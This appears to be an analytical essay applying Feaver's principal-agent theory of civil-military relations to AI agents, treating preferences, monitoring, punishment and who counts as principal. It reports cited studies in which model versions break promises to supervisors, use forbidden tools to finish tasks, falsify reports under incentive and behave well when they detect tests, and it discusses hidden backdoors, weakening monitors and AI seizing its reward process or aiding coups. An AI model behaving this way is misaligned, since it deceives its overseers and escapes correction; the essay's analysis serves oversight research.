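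In the first dispute, from 2013 to 2016, the Air Force wanted to retire the A-10 and spend the money on newer aircraft. The Obama administration agreed, but Congress forbade it. In the second, from 2017 to 2019, the Air Force wanted to keep space operations for itself. Congress was also reluctant to create a separate Space Force, but President Trump pressed for one and eventually got it.

The third dispute, from 1991 to 1993, concerned the ban on women flying in combat. The Air Force favored repeal, and Congress repealed the ban over the objections of the first President Bush. But the law left room for later policies that kept women out of combat assignments. Harnly concludes that the Air Force would have been better off with less discretion, because a stricter law would have locked in the result it wanted. From this she infers that agents tend to want discretion in carrying out decisions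 they lost and firm instructions for decisions they won.

That makes autonomy a less dependable reward than Feaver assumed. The three cases can't show how often divided principals strengthen the military, because Harnly picked two of them for seeming likely to contradict the usual view. But they do suggest that the outcome depends partly on which branch has the legal authority to decide, whose voters would lose a base or an aircraft, and which side builds the stronger coalition.

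### Norms, and countries where coups are possible

Feaver later judged that his 1996 article had been right in theory but perhaps not in practice. That judgment is also relevant to *Armed Servants*, because he now puts more weight on norms that build trust. The book accounts for norms, since honor narrows the preference gap, but it doesn't treat trust separately, and trust can affect both sides at once. A president who distrusts the generals may read an honest cost estimate as obstruction and monitor them more closely, though they have done nothing to deserve it.

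Feaver also assumes that the military accepts punishment from civilians, so he doubts that the theory fits countries prone to coups. He is not entirely consistent, because he also suggests that the theory might help there. He describes a coup as the ultimate in shirking, since it turns the agent into the principal.

*Agency Theory* takes up that suggestion and argues that Feaver was too cautious. As long as a civilian government is not a front for the army, the government and the army are still trying to get the better of each other, and the theory can help judge who is winning. It also suggests remedies that a new democracy can adopt quickly, whereas a professional ethos may take many years to develop.

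A weak government can also rely on its neighbors to punish its military. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community sent troops into Lesotho in response to a suspected coup, and the African Union suspended Mauritania after its coup in 2005. For lesser offenses, the article suggests that other states could withdraw training, expel a country's officers from their military colleges or exclude its units from joint African forces.

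The article concedes that the action against Mauritania did not reverse the coup, and it presents these penalties as possible deterrents more than proven ones. In Feaver's version, officers choose only between working and shirking, so a harsher penalty makes working more attractive. But officers who can overthrow the government have a third choice, and the threat of a harsh penalty may lead them to take it.

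## Which of the theory's premises hold for AI agents?

Few writers on AI seem to have drawn on *Armed Servants*, but many have used the economics behind it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) combines that economics with agency law, which covers people who act for others, and considers holding AI agents to a duty of loyalty. It also considers training them to be unsure what their principal wants, so that they ask when an instruction is vague. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also serves the wider society.

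The standard economic models fit AI loosely. Most assume that the principal knows which actions the agent can take, that a court will enforce their contract, and that the agent is not far more capable than the principal. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), they also assume a single principal with more bargaining power than the agent, whereas a government that buys AI often depends on a vendor.

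Feaver's version of agency theory requires an agent that has preferences and anticipates consequences, a principal who can detect shirking without too great a burden, and a punishment that deters. It also assumes that everyone knows who the principal is and that the principal has the right to command. Feaver was writing about soldiers and did not make the comparison with AI agents.

### Does an AI agent have preferences?

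*Artificial Intelligence in Government* holds that AI systems lack intention, but that their outputs can depart from the principal's goals because of biased training data, faulty specifications or vague objectives. If this account were complete, Feaver's theory would be of little use. A system that goes wrong because of bad data is more like an incompetent army than a disobedient one, and threatening to punish it would not improve it.

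A study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI provides some evidence that AI models adjust their behavior to what they expect an evaluator to reward (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, nobody can tell from the outside which it has learned.

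The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a single training run and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain file-editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

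A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 percent. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a similar pattern on a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports. Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial coding style choices. The results changed much less over training when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the models had not simply become more sensitive to authority in general.

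This looks a lot like the responsiveness to consequences that Feaver's theory requires, but the late version responded to the wrong party, like an officer who behaves well for the inspector and ignores the secretary of defense. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one training run, without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. It does not show whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

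In Feaver's model, civilians largely have to live with the gap between their preferences and the military's. They can choose whom to promote and what to teach at West Point, but they have to work with adults who already have convictions. Developers have far more power over what an AI agent wants, so for them the gap is partly a design choice. To check their method, for example, Højmark and colleagues built three versions of an OpenAI model with known loyalties: one to users, one to the grader and one to OpenAI's leadership. They collected examples of the model acting for the chosen party, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own goal, and trained the model on the edited examples.

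The design is not very precise, though. The version trained to favor users still slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. o3's growing tendency to favor its grader seems to have been a side effect of training it to be more capable. A developer can therefore create a preference gap unintentionally, and may not know how large it is.

### Can the principal catch an AI agent shirking?

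In some ways an AI agent is easier to monitor than a general. A government can log every command the agent issues, rerun a task with one detail changed, and have a second AI model review the log. Officers resent intrusive monitoring, which is one of its drawbacks in Feaver's theory. An AI agent has no obvious reason to resent it, so the drawbacks are mostly computing expense, staff time and delay.

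Developers can even look for signs of a model's reasoning in its internal activity, which a secretary of defense cannot do with a general who submits a cost estimate. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8. It detected signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

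But a full record is useful only if someone can recognize shirking in it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. Models can also recognize tests. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user wanted. Officers also try to impress inspectors, but an inspector visiting a base at least knows that it is real.

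In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, points out that many AI agents may share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A flaw in one agent may therefore be present in all of them, whereas one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others. This makes the flaw more dangerous but also easier to find. If each inspection has a 5 percent chance of exposing the flaw and the inspections are independent, a government that inspects 100 copies has an over 99 percent chance of exposing it at least once.

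Repeated inspections of an AI agent may not be independent. Nichols mentions experiments in which Anthropic trained models with hidden behavior that survived safety training. If such a flaw appears only in response to a particular signal, 100 inspections without the signal are little better than one. In wartime, commanders also want agents that keep working when the enemy has cut communications. Nobody can watch those agents in real time, and their records may be lost with the equipment.

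Monitoring has become cheaper, but it isn't necessarily more likely to detect shirking. A government could pay to monitor its AI agents closely and get mostly records that don't help it detect shirking.

### Does punishment deter an AI agent?

Nichols writes that when a person fails, there is someone to retrain, relieve or punish. Commanders can pull a failed AI agent from a mission, but it has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols doesn't mention Feaver, but his point threatens a central part of Feaver's model, the condition under which an agent works. That condition multiplies the chances of detection and punishment by how much the punishment hurts the agent. If the punishment means nothing to the agent, the product is zero however good the monitoring is.

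Governments can still withdraw an AI agent, reduce its autonomy or retrain it. These measures can protect the principal even if they deter no one. Withdrawal prevents further harm from that agent whether or not it cares about being withdrawn, and reduced autonomy works the same way. For officers, reduced autonomy is also a penalty because they want to be left alone, but there is no general reason to expect an AI agent to want this.

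Retraining goes further because it can change what the agent would do next time. A court-martial leaves an officer's preferences roughly unchanged but gives the officer more reason not to act on them. Successful retraining would narrow the gap between the agent's preferences and the government's, so the government would need less deterrence. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may change only a model's predictions about what will be rewarded. The model would then behave well wherever it predicted that it would be graded and keep its old tendencies elsewhere. If it also acted to avoid modification, the threat of retraining would give it a reason to hide those tendencies.

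Rewards might partly substitute for punishment. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems things they want that take few resources to provide, and withholding them from a system that developers notice acting dangerously. The most likely such preference is some form of reward-seeking. The proposal resembles Feaver's use of autonomy as an incentive. It works only if the AI system has such a preference and acts as though developers will keep their promise, and it still fails when nobody notices the dangerous act.

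AI agents should be politically easier to punish than generals. Truman risked a backlash when he removed MacArthur, but an AI agent has no war record and no supporters in Congress or the ranks. A president may still hesitate to withdraw an AI system if the armed forces have come to depend on it, just as experienced chiefs are hard to replace. Punishing one agent may also do less to deter others. Officers heard about MacArthur's removal, but one model's withdrawal can influence another model only if information about it is included in that model's training data or instructions.

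Nichols wants penalties to fall instead on the commander who fields the agents, so that "no human can hide behind what their agents did". He proposes small trial units in which ten people, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer, run a force of AI agents. Each unit would have to keep its model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and a record of when humans intervened. He would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of lethal force.

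The threat of punishment can deter commanders because they have careers to lose and can decide when and where to use an agent. But they cannot inspect years of training by an outside company. If commanders expect blame for flaws they had no way to find, the threat will not make them more careful about those flaws, though it may lead them to refuse to use AI or to hide its failures. Developers are better able to prevent defects in training, and they respond to lost contracts and liability, but they have little control over an officer who uses a model in conditions for which nobody tested it.

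It seems better to penalize each party for what it could have prevented. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, takes a somewhat similar approach, assigning preventive, detective and corrective duties to five institutional actors. Actors who share responsibility may blame one another, so the records Nichols wants would matter even more, and people would have to be able to understand them. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI systems that people cannot monitor undermine accountability. That would affect commanders and developers as much as the systems themselves.

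### Who is the principal?

In Feaver's theory, civilian leaders command because voters chose them. An AI agent may have a second authority built in, the company that made it. In 2026 this led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Anthropic's contracts barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, Secretary Hegseth decided in January that the Pentagon's AI contracts should permit every lawful use. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and the company refused. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days. *DOD poised to move all classified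 AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move away from Claude was nearly complete for classified work.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called one version of the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

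Anthropic's refusal wasn't shirking, because a company that openly declines a contract term has not disobeyed an order. The right to be wrong gives civilians authority over people already in military service, but it doesn't imply that every supplier must sell on the government's terms. The appeals court's majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The feared change would have stopped Claude from performing functions that the department considered necessary and authorized by contract. This worry makes more sense if we think of the company as a private academy that trains officers and keeps control of the curriculum.

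Nichols makes the same point in terms of command. Agents that run on a vendor's servers answer to both the military unit and the vendor, but only one of them can be the commander. In the disputes described earlier, Congress and the president both had an electoral mandate. A vendor has none, so when its model is hard to replace, its terms can amount to a defense policy that nobody voted for. There is also a democratic argument for Anthropic's position. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's claim that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

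Removing the vendor's influence would settle who the principal is, but not whether the principal is legitimate. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, addresses that problem. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If obedient AI systems can do their work, those refusals no longer matter. When soldiers retreated from South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, their retreat would have been much less of an obstacle to President Yoon if he had been able to send machines instead.

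One possible reply is to build AI agents that object. An article in War on the Rocks describes a future drone that could warn troops in a ground assault about civilians and so help prevent violations of the laws of war. A similar system might refuse to help close a legislature. Developers or lawmakers could write and publish the rule in advance, which is an advantage over relying entirely on an officer's judgment at the time. But the agent would still have to recognize when the rule applies. It might know the legal requirements for martial law better than a sergeant does, but still depend on the people giving the orders for its facts.

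Schake's objection to disobedient officers also applies to AI agents, since someone has to decide which lawful-looking orders they should refuse. If the company decides, it has the unelected control that the Pentagon complained about, but if the president decides, the refusals may not cover the president's own orders. Korinek and Balwit's distinction between alignment with an operator and alignment with society is useful here, because an AI system can be perfectly aligned with an operator who acts against everyone else.

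### Everyday disobedience and coups

Feaver's theory explains padded estimates, leaks and slow compliance by a military that accepts civilians' right to punish it. AI agents already misbehave in similarly minor ways, such as breaking a promise to finish a coding task. But the most serious fear about AI is that capable systems will escape human control, which is closer to a coup. Højmark and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a reward-seeking model may try to seize the process that rewards it. A system that succeeded would control its own punishment, so the threat of punishment in Feaver's theory would no longer restrain it.

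Forethought's scenario falls outside the theory for the opposite reason. An AI agent that helps a president overthrow the constitution may do everything its immediate principal asks, in the way he asks, which the theory defines as working. The president is shirking against the voters, and his monitoring of the agent will not detect that.
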